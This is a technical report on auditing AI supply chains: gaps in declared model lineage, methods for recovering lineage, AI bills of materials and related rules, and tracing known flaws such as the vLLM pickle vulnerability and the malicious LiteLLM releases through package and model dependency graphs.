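All these figures assume that every link has the same 68.5% chance of being declared, which is also doubtful. The sample contains only popular models, and obscure models in the middle of a lineage may have worse documentation. Even for popular models, sampling error means the rate could be between about 63% and 74%, which would make the two-link figure 39% to 55% if links are declared independently.

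Deletions also break links between models. In an average week, publishers deleted 127 models that others had used as bases, leaving 528 downstream models untraceable. An organisation can protect itself by keeping a copy of each model in its lineages, where the licence allows, along with the model card.

Gaps in lineage metadata also distort the measures of exposure defined earlier, because they make deep exposure look rarer than it is. Suppose 300 systems each run a model with one flaw in its lineage. The flaw is in the deployed model itself (depth one) in 100 systems, in the parent (depth two) in another 100, and in the grandparent (depth three) in the last 100. The true system share is 200 in 300, or 67%. If omissions are independent, an auditor relying on declared parents would find all 100 cases at depth one, about 69 at depth two, and 47 at depth three. The measured share would be 116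 in 216, or 54%, and the audit would wrongly clear 84 systems.

### Recovering lineage from behaviour

A derived model usually still resembles its base, so an auditor can look for a missing parent by comparing the models themselves. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, do this without access to the weights. Their test works as follows:

1. Send the same random prompts to the deployed model, the suspected base and a set of control models presumed to be unrelated. The prompts avoid stock phrases, which most models would complete in the same way.
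2. Count how often the deployed model's first token (a word or part of one) matches that of each other model.
3. Report a match only if the agreement with the suspected base is significantly higher than the agreement with every control, after a correction for making several comparisons.

Suppose the deployed model agrees with the suspected base on 60% of prompts and with the closest control on 55%. With 300 prompts, a standard one-sided test for comparing two proportions puts the probability of a gap this large arising by chance at about 11%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. With 3,000 prompts, the probability falls below 0.01%, so the result would count as a match.

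Nikolić and colleagues tried this on two collections of Hugging Face models, with more than 600 models in total and none above 4 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). With 3,000 prompts per model, 90% to 95% of the reported matches were correct, and the test found 80% to 90% of the derived models. With more prompts, the test found more derived models but also began to pick up weak similarities between models with no shared lineage. With only four controls, the share of correct matches fell to 55% in the collection of larger models.

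Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, later ran the same test on their own collection of 176 models. Judging by their percentages, the test found 146 of 160 derived models and raised one false alarm among 2,400 unrelated pairs.

This test is particularly useful after a warning about a specific base model, because the auditor can compare the deployed model directly with that base, however many undeclared models there are between them. The auditor can also reuse the base's and controls' answers, so each additional system needs only 3,000 short queries. However, heavy fine-tuning can hide the resemblance, and Nikolić and colleagues did not test the method against publishers who disguise a model's origin.

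### Recovering lineage from weights

Similarity alone cannot show which of two models came first, because a parent and the model derived from it resemble each other equally. Two models fine-tuned from the same base also resemble each other. Li and colleagues determine which model is the parent by using a third model from the same family, which they call a witness.

A model's weights are like a point on a map. If the parent is at the centre, with one child a kilometre to the east and another a kilometre to the north, the directions from the parent to the two children form a right angle, which has a cosine of 0. From the eastern child, the parent is due west and the other child is north-west, so the angle is 45 degrees and the cosine is 0.71. Real models have billions of dimensions, but separate fine-tuning runs still tend to move the weights in quite different directions. To decide which of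 two models is the parent, the method computes the cosine from each one and picks the model with the lower value.

The paper also works out when this rule succeeds. Let *ρ* be the cosine of the angle between the two children's changes, seen from the parent. Let *λ* be the size of the tested child's change divided by the size of the witness's change. Then:

- cosine seen from the parent = *ρ*
- cosine seen from the child = (*λ* − *ρ*) ÷ √(*λ*² + 1 − 2*λρ*)

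The rule requires the second value to be higher than the first, which is true whenever *ρ* < *λ*/2. If both changes are the same size, the angle between them must exceed 60 degrees. The rule can therefore fail if the two children had similar training, or if the tested child barely changed while the witness changed a lot.

In tests on 16 model families, the method picked the right parent in 95.3% of parent–child pairs. A variant that compares only the main directions of change found the root of every family. Telling parent–child pairs from sibling pairs was harder, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4% (guessing would score 50%). The full evaluation took about eight hours on one graphics processor, or under three minutes per model.

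An auditor should expect somewhat worse results in practice. The method needs the weights of all three models, and someone must already have established that they belong to one family. Li and colleagues also took their correct answers from the lineage declared on Hugging Face, so they tested the method on models whose publishers had documented them. Each family consisted of a base model and models listed as its fine-tunes. They tested only five longer lineages, and the method ordered all five correctly, but it was given the root in advance.

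Two other papers address whole family trees. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) uses only the probabilities that each model assigns to given texts, so it doesn't need the weights. Fine-tuning makes a model fit its training examples unusually well, and models derived from it inherit some of that fit, which can be used to link parent to child. The paper's TRACE-Edge method reconstructed 25 test trees, including their intermediate models, better than the methods it was compared with. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) discusses an earlier method, MoTHer, which reconstructs trees from simple measurements of the weights. MoTHer had performed very well on a collection of models generated for that purpose, and the paper provides a more varied collection as a harder test.

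Recovering undeclared links could still make lineages much more visible. If a test found 80% of them, the chance of seeing any given link would rise from 68.5% to about 94%. A two-link lineage would then be fully visible 88% of the time instead of 47%, and a three-link lineage 82% instead of 32%, again assuming independence. However, all these methods need access to the candidate parent, so they can't identify a parent if its publisher has deleted it and nobody has kept a copy.

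### What a bill of materials can record

The usual way to store and share the inventory is a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's components and the relations between them. A bill of materials for software is called an SBOM, and many people call one that includes models and datasets an AI BOM. The two main formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. According to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from OWASP, a software-security organisation, and both are now formal standards.

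SPDX and CycloneDX have both added support for AI. SPDX 3.0 has profiles for models and datasets, although *AIGen* (Pepe and D'Amici, 2026) found few tools that could fill them in automatically. A CycloneDX file can list a model as a component with its name, version, identifier and licence, along with model-card details such as training datasets, settings and known limitations. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) extends CycloneDX with a field for the hash of the model file, which ties the entry to one exact set of weights.

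In practice, most of the AI fields are empty. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran OWASP's generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The generated files scored an average of 54 out of 100 for completeness. Every file had the required fields, such as a serial number, but on average only 20% of the model-card fields were filled. About 73% of files listed a licence and 39% identified a dataset. All but a handful described the model, but only 211 of the descriptions were substantive.

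These scores partly reflect the generator. For nearly every model, it filled the same two of the five metadata fields it checks, giving a metadata score of 40%. A field also counts towards the score if it has any content, even if that content is false. More importantly for an audit, the generator works from what the publisher has put on Hugging Face, so if the publisher never declared a parent, the CycloneDX file will not list one.

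### What the rules require

The Cyber Resilience Act (European Union, 2024) requires manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to draw up a bill of materials "covering at the very least the top-level dependencies of the products". The annex containing this requirement doesn't define "top-level dependencies", but the natural reading is direct dependencies. In the study by Zerouali and colleagues, a check limited to direct dependencies would have wrongly cleared 27% to 41% of exposed applications. The annex also doesn't mention AI models. Even if a model counts as a dependency, a manufacturer whose chatbot runs somebody else's fine-tuned model could meet the requirement without naming the base model.

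The Act also requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and this rule covers dependencies at any depth. A manufacturer that lists only its direct dependencies could therefore comply with the rule on bills of materials but break this one because of a flaw in an indirect dependency. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, although the reporting duties in Article 14 began on 11 September 2026. The Act lets manufacturers decide whether to share the bill of materials with users.

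The guidance published by CISA and its partners in July 2026 recommends much more but is not binding. The 2021 version required only top-level dependencies, because the tools of the time could do little better. Under the new version, the list should include every component, including transitive dependencies, and be complete enough that a customer can rule out a newly reported flaw if the flawed component is not listed. The list's authors should also say whether a missing detail is unknown to them or deliberately withheld. The guidance adds no fields of its own for AI systems. Authors may also leave out files that are not code, which some might take to include model weights and chat templates.

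The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) covers models more fully in its guidance on bills of materials for AI, published in May 2026. Its list of minimum elements includes a hash, version and identifier for each model, the provenance of datasets, the external services the system calls and the tools it uses. It mentions tokenisers as an example of input processing. Each model's description should cover its lineage, such as the model it was fine-tuned from. A general element for relations between components can also record that one "is largely derived from" another. The list has no separate element for adapters or chat templates, so a supplier could follow it closely and omit both.

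The G7 guidance is also voluntary, but it could help companies meet some of their obligations under the EU's AI Act, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' briefing *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). For now, an organisation that buys AI systems will have to ask for a full inventory in its contracts. The request should cover transitive packages, a hash for every model and adapter, the chat template and loading code, and each model's lineage back to the root, with any unknown links marked.

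## Tracing a flaw in a shared library

With an inventory, an auditor can trace a flaw in a shared AI library much as in any other software. The libraries that run, train and connect language models are ordinary packages on PyPI and npm, so the backward search and the call-path check both work as before. The package graph can still be misleading when a malicious release does harm without being called, or when developers have copied flawed code from one project to another, which leaves no link between the projects in the graph.

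### Exposure among language-model packages

Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, mapped the packages that people use to build and run language models. They collected 54,393 packages by keyword search and kept the 13,486 that proved relevant, about three quarters of them from PyPI and the rest from npm. Their graph has 28,704 dependencies between these packages. They then matched 180 known flaws to the graph and counted the packages that each flaw exposes, layer by layer:

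| Layer | Mean packages exposed | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 3 | 59 |
| 2 | 142.1 | 5 | 1,043 |
| 3 | 237.8 | 31 | 580 |
| 4 | 54.1 | 82 | 82 |
| 5 | 13 | 17 | 17 |

At layer two, a flaw exposes a mean of 142 packages but a median of about five, because a few flaws expose hundreds and pull the mean up. Those flaws are in hubs, the packages that many others depend on directly. The library transformers, which loads and runs models, has 1,043 direct dependents in this graph, whereas 99.3% of packages have fewer than five. Few flaws expose close to 142 packages, so an auditor should look up the dependents of the affected package instead of relying on the mean.

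At layers four and five, the median is higher than the mean and equal to the maximum, so at least half of the flaws counted at layer four must expose exactly 82 packages. Unrelated packages would rarely have identical counts, so these are probably several flaws in one hub, each counted separately with the same dependents.

The five means almost certainly cover different sets of flaws, so their sum of about 455 isn't a valid estimate of how many packages an average flaw exposes. Each row probably leaves out the flaws that never reach that layer. If the fourth row covered all 180 flaws, at least 90 of them would expose 82 packages at layer four, which is unlikely in a graph where very few packages have many dependents.

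Suppose there are ten flaws. Nine expose two packages each at layer one and none beyond. The tenth, in a hub, exposes 100 packages at layer one and 60 at layer two. The mean is 11.8 at layer one and 60 at layer two, where only the tenth flaw counts. Adding these gives 71.8, but the ten flaws expose 178 packages between them, or 17.8 each. The correct calculation weights each layer by the number of flaws that reach it:

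- mean exposure per flaw = (*n*₁*m*₁ + *n*₂*m*₂ + …) ÷ *N*

Here *N* is the number of flaws, *n*ₖ the number that reach layer *k*, and *m*ₖ the mean number of packages those flaws expose at that layer. Hu and colleagues do not report *n*ₖ, so readers can't calculate the total from the table. The example also casts doubt on their finding that exposure peaks at layer three. In the example, the mean rises fivefold from layer one to layer two, even though no flaw exposes more packages at layer two than at layer one.

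The layers may not match depth as defined earlier, either. The paper describes layer one as "direct impact", but no flaw exposes more than 59 packages in that layer, even though one of the flaws is in transformers, which has 1,043 direct dependents. The maximum for layer two is 1,043, so layer two probably holds the direct dependents (depth one), and layer one probably holds something nearer the flaw, perhaps the flawed package's own releases.

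According to the paper, the transformers flaw reaches 1,336 packages. If 1,043 of these are direct dependents, only about 22% are at depth two or more, compared with over 80% for Log4j. Part of the difference may be because the graph leaves out most general-purpose packages, so it misses any dependency path that runs through one of them. But many developers of language-model software also choose transformers themselves, which makes a flaw in it easier to find with an audit that checks only direct dependencies.

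The count of 1,336 probably overstates current exposure. The flaw affects versions of transformers before 4.36.0, but the 1,043 dependents are those of version 4.49.0, which already has the fix. The figure is better read as the number of packages that a new flaw in transformers could reach. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a flaw does harm only if a dependent package calls the flawed code, but they did not check for call paths to it. In Maven, only 1.2% of exposed package versions had such a path.

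### Flawed versions in model repositories

Many developers of open models also publish code, with a file that lists the packages it needs. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that studied npm, checked 52 of these code repositories in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*. They found dependency files in 33, and 25 of those (75.8%) allowed at least one package version with a known flaw.

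The sample is so small that even if the 33 repositories were chosen at random, the true share could be anywhere from about 59% to 87%. Another part of the paper gives the number with dependency files as 30, which would raise the share to 83%. The other repositories do not list their packages in either of the files the researchers looked for, so their exposure is unknown.

The 75.8% also combines guaranteed and potential exposure. Of the requirements that accepted a range of versions, 28.5% allowed at least one flawed version, and of those that specified an exact version, 19.8% specified a flawed one. The repository for StarCoder, a model that writes code, required exactly version 4.28.1 of transformers, which has a known flaw. Of the 22 requirements for transformers across all the repositories, 18 allowed a flawed version.

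The repositories declare all of these dependencies directly, so the study does not measure exposure at depth two or more. The eight repositories with clean files may still be exposed through indirect dependencies. An audit of direct dependencies alone would flag the other 25.

Running systems also often have flaws in programs that their operators chose directly. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined 63,243 language-model services open to the internet in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* and found a remotely exploitable flaw in 45.6% of them. Over 90% of the vulnerable services ran one of a few popular programs, such as Ollama, Open WebUI and Dify. Operators install these by name, so an organisation that finds one of them out of date should update it before searching for flaws in indirect dependencies.

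### Following one flaw outward from vLLM

vLLM is an inference server, a program that runs a language model and answers requests from other software. NVD's *CVE-2025-30165 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in the way it shares work between machines. When a model runs on several machines, the secondary ones receive messages from a primary one and decode them with pickle, the Python format that can run code when a program opens it. Someone who could tamper with the messages might therefore be able to run code on the secondary machines.

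An auditor can find out which systems the flaw affects by starting at the flawed code and checking, at each level of dependents, whether anything runs that code.

1. **vLLM itself.** Only the older of its two engines, V0, contains the flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025), the formal record, adds that V0 has been off by default since version 0.8.0. Even then, the flaw matters only when vLLM splits a model across several machines, which the maintainers do not expect to be common.
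2. **Packages that depend on vLLM.** Some of these start its engine and others may never do so. A package for testing models might install vLLM as one of several ways to run them, for example, and then use another.
3. **The application.** It may call one of those packages, or it may send requests over the network to a separate vLLM server. In the second case the application's package list doesn't mention vLLM at all, so the auditor has to get the link from the inventory of services.
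4. **The deployment.** The auditor checks the server's version, engine setting and number of machines, and who can reach the network between them.

Suppose four systems in an organisation use vLLM:

| System | How it uses vLLM | Does the flawed code run? |
|---|---|---|
| Summariser | A testing package installed version 0.7, but the system runs its model another way | No, because nothing starts the engine |
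| Translator | Sends requests to a version 0.7 server on one machine | No, because there is no second machine |
| Transcriber | Sends requests to a version 0.8 server on two machines, with default settings | No, because the server uses the newer engine |
| Code assistant | Sends requests to a version 0.7 server on two machines | Yes |

All four are exposed, but only the code assistant runs the flawed code. A static call graph would probably show a path to that code in all three servers, because such graphs ignore settings. For this flaw, spending ten minutes reading the server's configuration would be more useful than analyzing its code in detail.

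The code assistant is affected if an attacker can get a harmful message to its secondary machine. That machine accepts messages from the primary one, so the attacker would need control of the primary machine or of the network between them. The maintainers recommend a secure network. They decided not to fix V0 because doing so would have required extensive changes to an engine that was no longer the default. An auditor therefore can't look for a patched version of V0 to determine whether the assistant is affected. CISA's May 2025 assessment in the MITRE record listed no known attacks using the flaw but rated its potential technical impact as "total".

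A call graph can also miss a real path. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ms-swift, a toolkit for training models. The toolkit's web interface starts a training run by issuing an operating-system command, and the program this command starts loads a model file unsafely. No function in the interface calls the loading function, so a call graph stops at the command. AI software often starts one program from another like this, so an auditor should look for such commands before concluding that a system never runs the flawed code.

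### Malicious releases of LiteLLM

The maintainers of LiteLLM and the registry that hosted it have confirmed the attack of March 2026. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) and OSV's public advisory, *PYSEC-2026-2*, both list 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 as the malicious versions. The credential stealer in version 1.82.8 ran even during installation with pip, Python's usual installer, so a call-path check gives no protection against it. Version 1.82.7 did harm only on import, but 1.82.8 came out 13 minutes later and was the version most installers would choose from then on.

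A current inventory will show a coding vulnerability, which remains in a system until somebody updates the package, but it can miss an attack like this because the stealer needed to run only once. If a build server installed 1.82.8 on the morning of the attack and a clean version the next day, the inventory would list only the clean version, although the attacker might still hold working passwords and keys. The auditor therefore has to find out what each machine installed while the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM has published scripts that search the logs of two common build services for those versions.

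The sources disagree about how long that was:

| Source | Time available | Downloads of the malicious versions |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | over 119,000 |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| LiteLLM | about 40 minutes | not given |

The first row comes from PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). PyPI runs the registry and carried out the quarantine, so its figures are probably the most reliable. An auditor should still search a longer period. LiteLLM advises checking everything installed between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC on 24 March, which covers all three estimates and takes little extra work.

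The download figures don't measure the number of victims. Some sites automatically copy everything on PyPI, sometimes repeatedly, as a contributor points out in *liteLLM compromised?*, a thread on Python's discussion forum. One busy build server can also account for many downloads.

The dependency graph still helps identify which systems could have received the malicious versions. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* found 2,337 packages on PyPI that listed LiteLLM as a dependency. Of these, 2,054 (88%) accepted at least one of the two malicious versions, and 1,671 set no upper limit on the version. The other 283 excluded both malicious versions.

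FutureSearch did not follow the graph beyond these direct dependents, so nobody can calculate the share at depth two or more from its data. But FutureSearch was itself exposed indirectly, because a plugin in Cursor, a code editor with AI features, had brought in LiteLLM as a transitive dependency. A bug in the malware made it start copies of itself until the machine crashed, and FutureSearch discovered the attack when an engineer investigated. Without that bug, the attack might have gone unnoticed for longer.

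A project's version range can allow a malicious version that the project never installs. Many teams use a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every package in a build. If they made theirs before the attack and did not regenerate it during the attack, their builds stayed on a safe version. LiteLLM's official container image was safe for a similar reason. But a lock file protects only the builds that use it. When someone installs a library afresh, the installer follows the version range the library declares and ignores the library's own lock file. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations took the newest version.

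The attackers probably got in through a build tool, which the package graph doesn't include. LiteLLM's maintainers believe that the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that they used in their build process and that attackers had already compromised. PyPI also attributes the attack to credentials exposed through Trivy. LiteLLM does not need Trivy to run, so its list of dependencies would not include it. A supplier that wants to trace this kind of attack has to inventory its build tools and the credentials that each of them can read.

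Attackers had already compromised a dependency of PyTorch in 2022 and used it to steal SSH keys, which give access to servers (Arif, Lou and Zheng, *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, 2026). For a project that depended directly on PyTorch, the malicious package was at depth two.

### Code copied between inference servers

In November 2025, Oligo Security, a security software company, reported nearly identical flaws in several inference servers, including the vLLM flaw described above. The others were in the open-source server SGLang, Meta's Llama Stack, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve. These programs received messages over a network without checking who had sent them, and decoded them with pickle.

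Oligo found that developers had copied code between some of the projects. SGLang's flawed file begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and Max Server borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Copying a file adds nothing to a project's list of dependencies, so a backward search from vLLM would not find the copies. Bundled libraries cause a similar problem, but they usually keep their name and version, which a copied file can lose.

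Other records confirm the flaws in at least two of the projects. The NVD and MITRE entries cover vLLM. In March 2026, CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, described two places where SGLang used pickle to decode network messages without authentication. Each is dangerous only if the operator has switched on a particular feature, so an auditor has to check the settings here too.

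The evidence for copying is less complete. Oligo names the origin of the copied code only for SGLang and Max Server. The Hacker News (2025) traces the whole group to the flaw in Meta's software, but that was the first one Oligo found and may not have been the first written. The Python library for ZeroMQ, the messaging system involved, has a convenient function that decodes messages with pickle, so some teams may have made the same mistake independently. The dependency graph would not connect the projects whether the teams copied the flaw or introduced it independently.

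Because no dependency linked the copies, each project needed its own repair:

| Project | State of the repair |
|---|---|
| Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with a safer format in October 2024 |
| vLLM | Left the old engine unrepaired; the newer default engine does not have the flaw |
| TensorRT-LLM | Added a check on the origin of messages in May 2025 |
| Max Server | Replaced pickle with a safer format in June 2025 |
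| SGLang | Incomplete repairs when Oligo reported |
| Sarathi-Serve | No repair when Oligo reported |

Further flaws of this kind have since appeared in SGLang. One CERT/CC note covers three more vulnerabilities, including another unsafe use of pickle. The latest note, *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026), dates from July. In both cases, no patch was available and the maintainers had not responded. An organisation that dealt with the vLLM flaw in 2025 by searching for vLLM would have missed its SGLang servers.

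Similar flaws seem to be common across AI software. Dong and colleagues examined 251 published vulnerabilities in 18 projects and found many that worked in much the same way. For example, nine vulnerabilities across five projects involved unsafe decoding of model files. Often the developers had written their own version of the same feature and left out the same safeguard, without copying any code.

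The easiest way for an auditor to look for copies is to search the source code for comments such as "adapted from" and for distinctive lines from the flawed file. This fails if developers removed the comment and rewrote the lines. *VulCoCo* (Bui, Tun and colleagues, 2025) starts from functions with known flaws, retrieves others that resemble them in wording or meaning, and uses a language model to assess whether each still contains the flaw.

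Dong and colleagues built InfraScope, a system of AI agents, to find flaws that recur in features that teams wrote independently. It works out how an attacker would trigger a published flaw, then looks for the same weakness in other projects. In a test with eight known flaws and 20 projects, it reported 31 suspected cases, of which 24 were real. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, found about one more real case but used over seven times as much text. A general coding agent may therefore be good enough for an organisation with only a few AI libraries to check, provided somebody reviews its reports.

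Coding agents can also spread a flaw within a project, even if no developer deliberately copies it. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested agents on tasks that included 20 pairs from real C and C++ projects. The agents wrote vulnerable code more often when the existing code was insecure. Telling them to be careful about security reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. It therefore makes sense to search the whole project for similar code after repairing one instance.

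When an auditor finds a copy, it is worth adding an arrow to the graph from the copying project to the original and labelling the arrow with the revision the developers copied. Later searches from a flaw in the original will reach the copy. The label matters because the copy can inherit only flaws that were already in that revision. It also shows the auditor that updating the original will not repair the copy.

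## Tracing a base model's flaw through derived models

When a flaw lies in a base model instead of a code library, the auditor has to search the graph of models. How much of the exposure lies at depth two or more depends heavily on the base model. Almost all known descendants of some popular base models are direct, but most descendants of others are further away, and an audit that checks only the parent named on each model card would miss them.

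### The model graph on Hugging Face

Chen and colleagues built their graph from the model cards of all 1,817,398 public models on Hugging Face on 25 June 2025. They sort the models as follows:

| Group | Models |
|---|---|
| No declared parent and no derived models | 1,251,376 |
| Roots, which have derived models but no declared parent | 25,184 |
| Derived by fine-tuning, including adapters | 427,475 |
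| Derived by quantisation | 100,564 |
| Derived by merging | 12,799 |

The last three rows add up to 540,838 derived models, or 30% of the total. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) also reports that fewer than 30% of models name a parent. Both graphs are incomplete because many publishers leave the parent field empty. The type of derivation can also be a guess, because Hugging Face infers it unless the publisher states it, according to its *Hub documentation*.

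A root model and all its descendants form a family. Of the 25,184 families, 80% contain five models or fewer, but 117 contain more than 1,000. The average family has 29 models. The family sizes add up to about 730,000, more than the 566,022 models with any declared relation, because a merged model and its descendants can each belong to several families.

Only 4.5% of derived models have descendants of their own. Of the 49,648 models that serve as a base for others, 25,184 are roots and the other 24,464 are derived. Every route of two or more steps passes through one of these derived models, so they are good places to look for a flaw that deeper models may inherit.

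The graph is already out of date. *modelDNA* (2026) reports 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. Individual families can also grow quickly. The one descended from the image generator FLUX.1-dev grew from 22,725 to 32,796 models between March and July 2025.

### Why chains make the graph look deeper than it is

Chen and colleagues also count chains, which are routes from a root to a model with no derived models. They find 1,008,871 chains, with an average length of 6 and a maximum of 40.

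These lengths appear to count models rather than the steps between them. For one chain of length 28, the paper reports 18.52% fine-tuning and 81.48% merging, which matches 5 and 22 operations out of 27. The average chain therefore has about five steps, and the longest has 39. The longest begins with c4ai-command-r-v01, a language model from Cohere, and ends with command-r-1-layer. Judging by the name, someone removed layers along the way.

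By the same reading, 60.8% of chains have two or more steps. The share of derived models that are two or more steps from a root could be quite different, because a merged model has a separate chain through each of its parents. When developers merge models that are themselves descended from merges, the number of chains multiplies.

Suppose a developer makes three fine-tuned versions of a base model and merges them into one. The developer then repeats the process twice, each time starting from the latest merged model. This produces 12 derived models and 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 routes from the base to the final merge, each with six steps. Suppose another 20 people each make one fine-tuned version of the base, and nobody builds on those. The family now has 47 chains, and 27 of them (57%) have six steps, but only one of the 32 derived models is six steps from the base.

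Something similar happens on Hugging Face. Merges make up 2.4% of derived models, yet merging is the most common operation in 48.5% of chains.

The published totals allow a rough estimate of the share of models instead:

1. Of the 540,838 derived models, 24,464 have descendants. The other 516,374 are at the ends of chains.
2. There are 1,008,871 − 613,853 = 395,018 chains with a single step. Every end model made directly from a root has at least one such chain, so at most 395,018 end models are direct descendants of a root.
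3. At least 516,374 − 395,018 = 121,356 end models are therefore two or more steps from any root. That is 22% of all derived models.

The true share is probably not much higher, since the 24,464 derived models with descendants could add at most 4.5 percentage points. Models merged from several roots could add a little more, because each accounts for several one-step chains.

A different count gives a similar answer. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million Hugging Face models and counted ordinary fine-tuning separately, excluding merges, adapters and quantised versions. They found 191,072 links from parent to child and 40,922 routes from grandparent to grandchild. Without merges, each model has only one parent, so each route leads to a different grandchild, and about 21% of the fine-tuned models have a recorded grandparent.

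Deeper models are also less popular. When Chen and colleagues divided each chain into thirds, models averaged 469,382 downloads in the third nearest the root and 1,029 in the furthest third. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7% of downloads go to models with two or more rounds of derivation, although its percentages for second-round operations add up to 16%. Whether the share is 7% or 16%, a typical download is much less likely than a typical derived model to have a grandparent. An organisation should still check the models it uses, since it may well have chosen a specialised one several steps from its root.

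### Exposure at depth in individual families

An average across all families is little help to an auditor who has just learned of a flaw in one base model. The paper by Chen and colleagues lists the number of models in each of the ten largest families, and also the ten models with the most direct dependents. Combining the two lists gives the share of models at depth two or more for the largest families. This calculation treats each derived model as the audited system, so a model made directly from the flawed base is exposed at depth one, and a chatbot that runs that model is exposed at depth two.

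The family size includes the root itself, so:

- share at depth two or more = 1 − direct dependents ÷ (family size − 1)

Qwen1.5-0.5B, a small language model from Alibaba, has a family of 32,554 models, including itself. Of its 32,553 descendants, 32,497 are direct and 56 (0.2%) are indirect.

The root models of four of the ten largest families are not on the list of models with the most direct dependents. The last model on that list has 3,997 direct dependents, so each of these four has at most that many. One of the four, Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B, has 13,724 descendants, so at least 9,727 of them must be at depth two or more.

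| Root model | Descendants | Direct | At depth two or more | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 32,553 | 32,497 | 56 | 0.2% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 32,324 | 32,173 | 151 | 0.5% |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 30,616 | 30,580 | 36 | 0.1% |
| gemma-2b | 23,871 | 23,792 | 79 | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13,724 | at most 3,997 | at least 9,727 | at least 71% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 11,186 | at most 3,997 | at least 7,189 | at least 64% |
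| Qwen2.5-7B | 9,931 | at most 3,997 | at least 5,934 | at least 60% |
| gemma-7b | 9,870 | 9,569 | 301 | 3% |
| distilbert-base-uncased | 9,509 | 9,205 | 304 | 3% |
| Meta-Llama-3-8B | 9,260 | at most 3,997 | at least 5,263 | at least 57% |

Checking declared parents would find nearly every recorded descendant of Qwen1.5-0.5B if that model had a flaw, but fewer than three in ten for a flaw in Llama-3.1-8B. A family's large size doesn't indicate that this check will miss many descendants, since the four largest families are also the four shallowest.

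The difference likely arises because companies often publish an original model together with a version tuned to follow instructions. If most developers start from the tuned version, their models are two steps from the original. Horwitz and colleagues saw a similar contrast in their own map of about 63,000 models. The region of connected language models was deep and complex, while the FLUX region was large but simple. Merging was about 35 times more common among language models than among vision models.

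Laufer and colleagues describe a smaller family descended from IBM's granite-3.1, with 146 derived models over five generations. Only 18 are direct descendants, so 128, or 88%, are at depth two or more. All 128 descend from two of the 18. If a flaw had survived in only one of those two, much of the family could still be free of it.

The table's figures are calculated from published totals, and the paper does not report the share of descendants at depth two or more. The lower bounds could be too high if repositories were renamed, because some derived models may list their parent under its old name and others under its new one. If the paper combines the two names when measuring the family but not when counting direct dependents, Llama-3.1-8B could have up to 3,997 direct dependents under each name. At least 5,730 descendants would then be at depth two or more, or 42% instead of 71%.

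Missing lineage could bias the figures in either direction. A deep model with no listed parent is left out of the family, along with anything derived from it. Someone who fine-tunes an already fine-tuned model may list only the original base, which makes the new model look like a direct descendant. Documentation also gets thinner down the generations. Laufer and colleagues found that a child's model card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derived models have cards labeled as automatically generated.

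Most organisations can more easily search upwards from their own models than downwards from the flawed base. An auditor with 300 deployed models might need a thousand lookups to trace them all to their base models, and can reuse the results after the next warning. Listing every descendant of Llama-3.1-8B could take more than 13,000 lookups, and nearly all the models found would belong to someone else.

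### Where flagged models turn up

The family trees show only how far a flaw could spread. To find out where known flawed models have actually spread, Nguyen and colleagues investigated 16,977 models that a security database run by the company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. They searched GitHub for each model's exact name, looked up its declared parents and derived models, and searched Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting applications.

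| Where they looked | Flagged models found there | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly container images, from 111 repositories |
| Models derived from a flagged model | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models, 43 of them also flagged |
| Hosted applications | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

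Very few flagged models have any derived models, and four flagged models account for almost half of the 419 derived models. Ultralytics/YOLO11, which detects objects in images, has 100 of them.

The search counted only direct use. A repository that runs one of the 419 derived models refers to that model by its own name, so the repository would not appear in the results unless the derived model was also flagged or the code also mentioned the parent. The 5,040 repositories are therefore exposed at depth one, and the study does not estimate how many others are exposed at greater depth. The authors consider their counts a lower bound on exposure, partly because some programs assemble a model's name while running.

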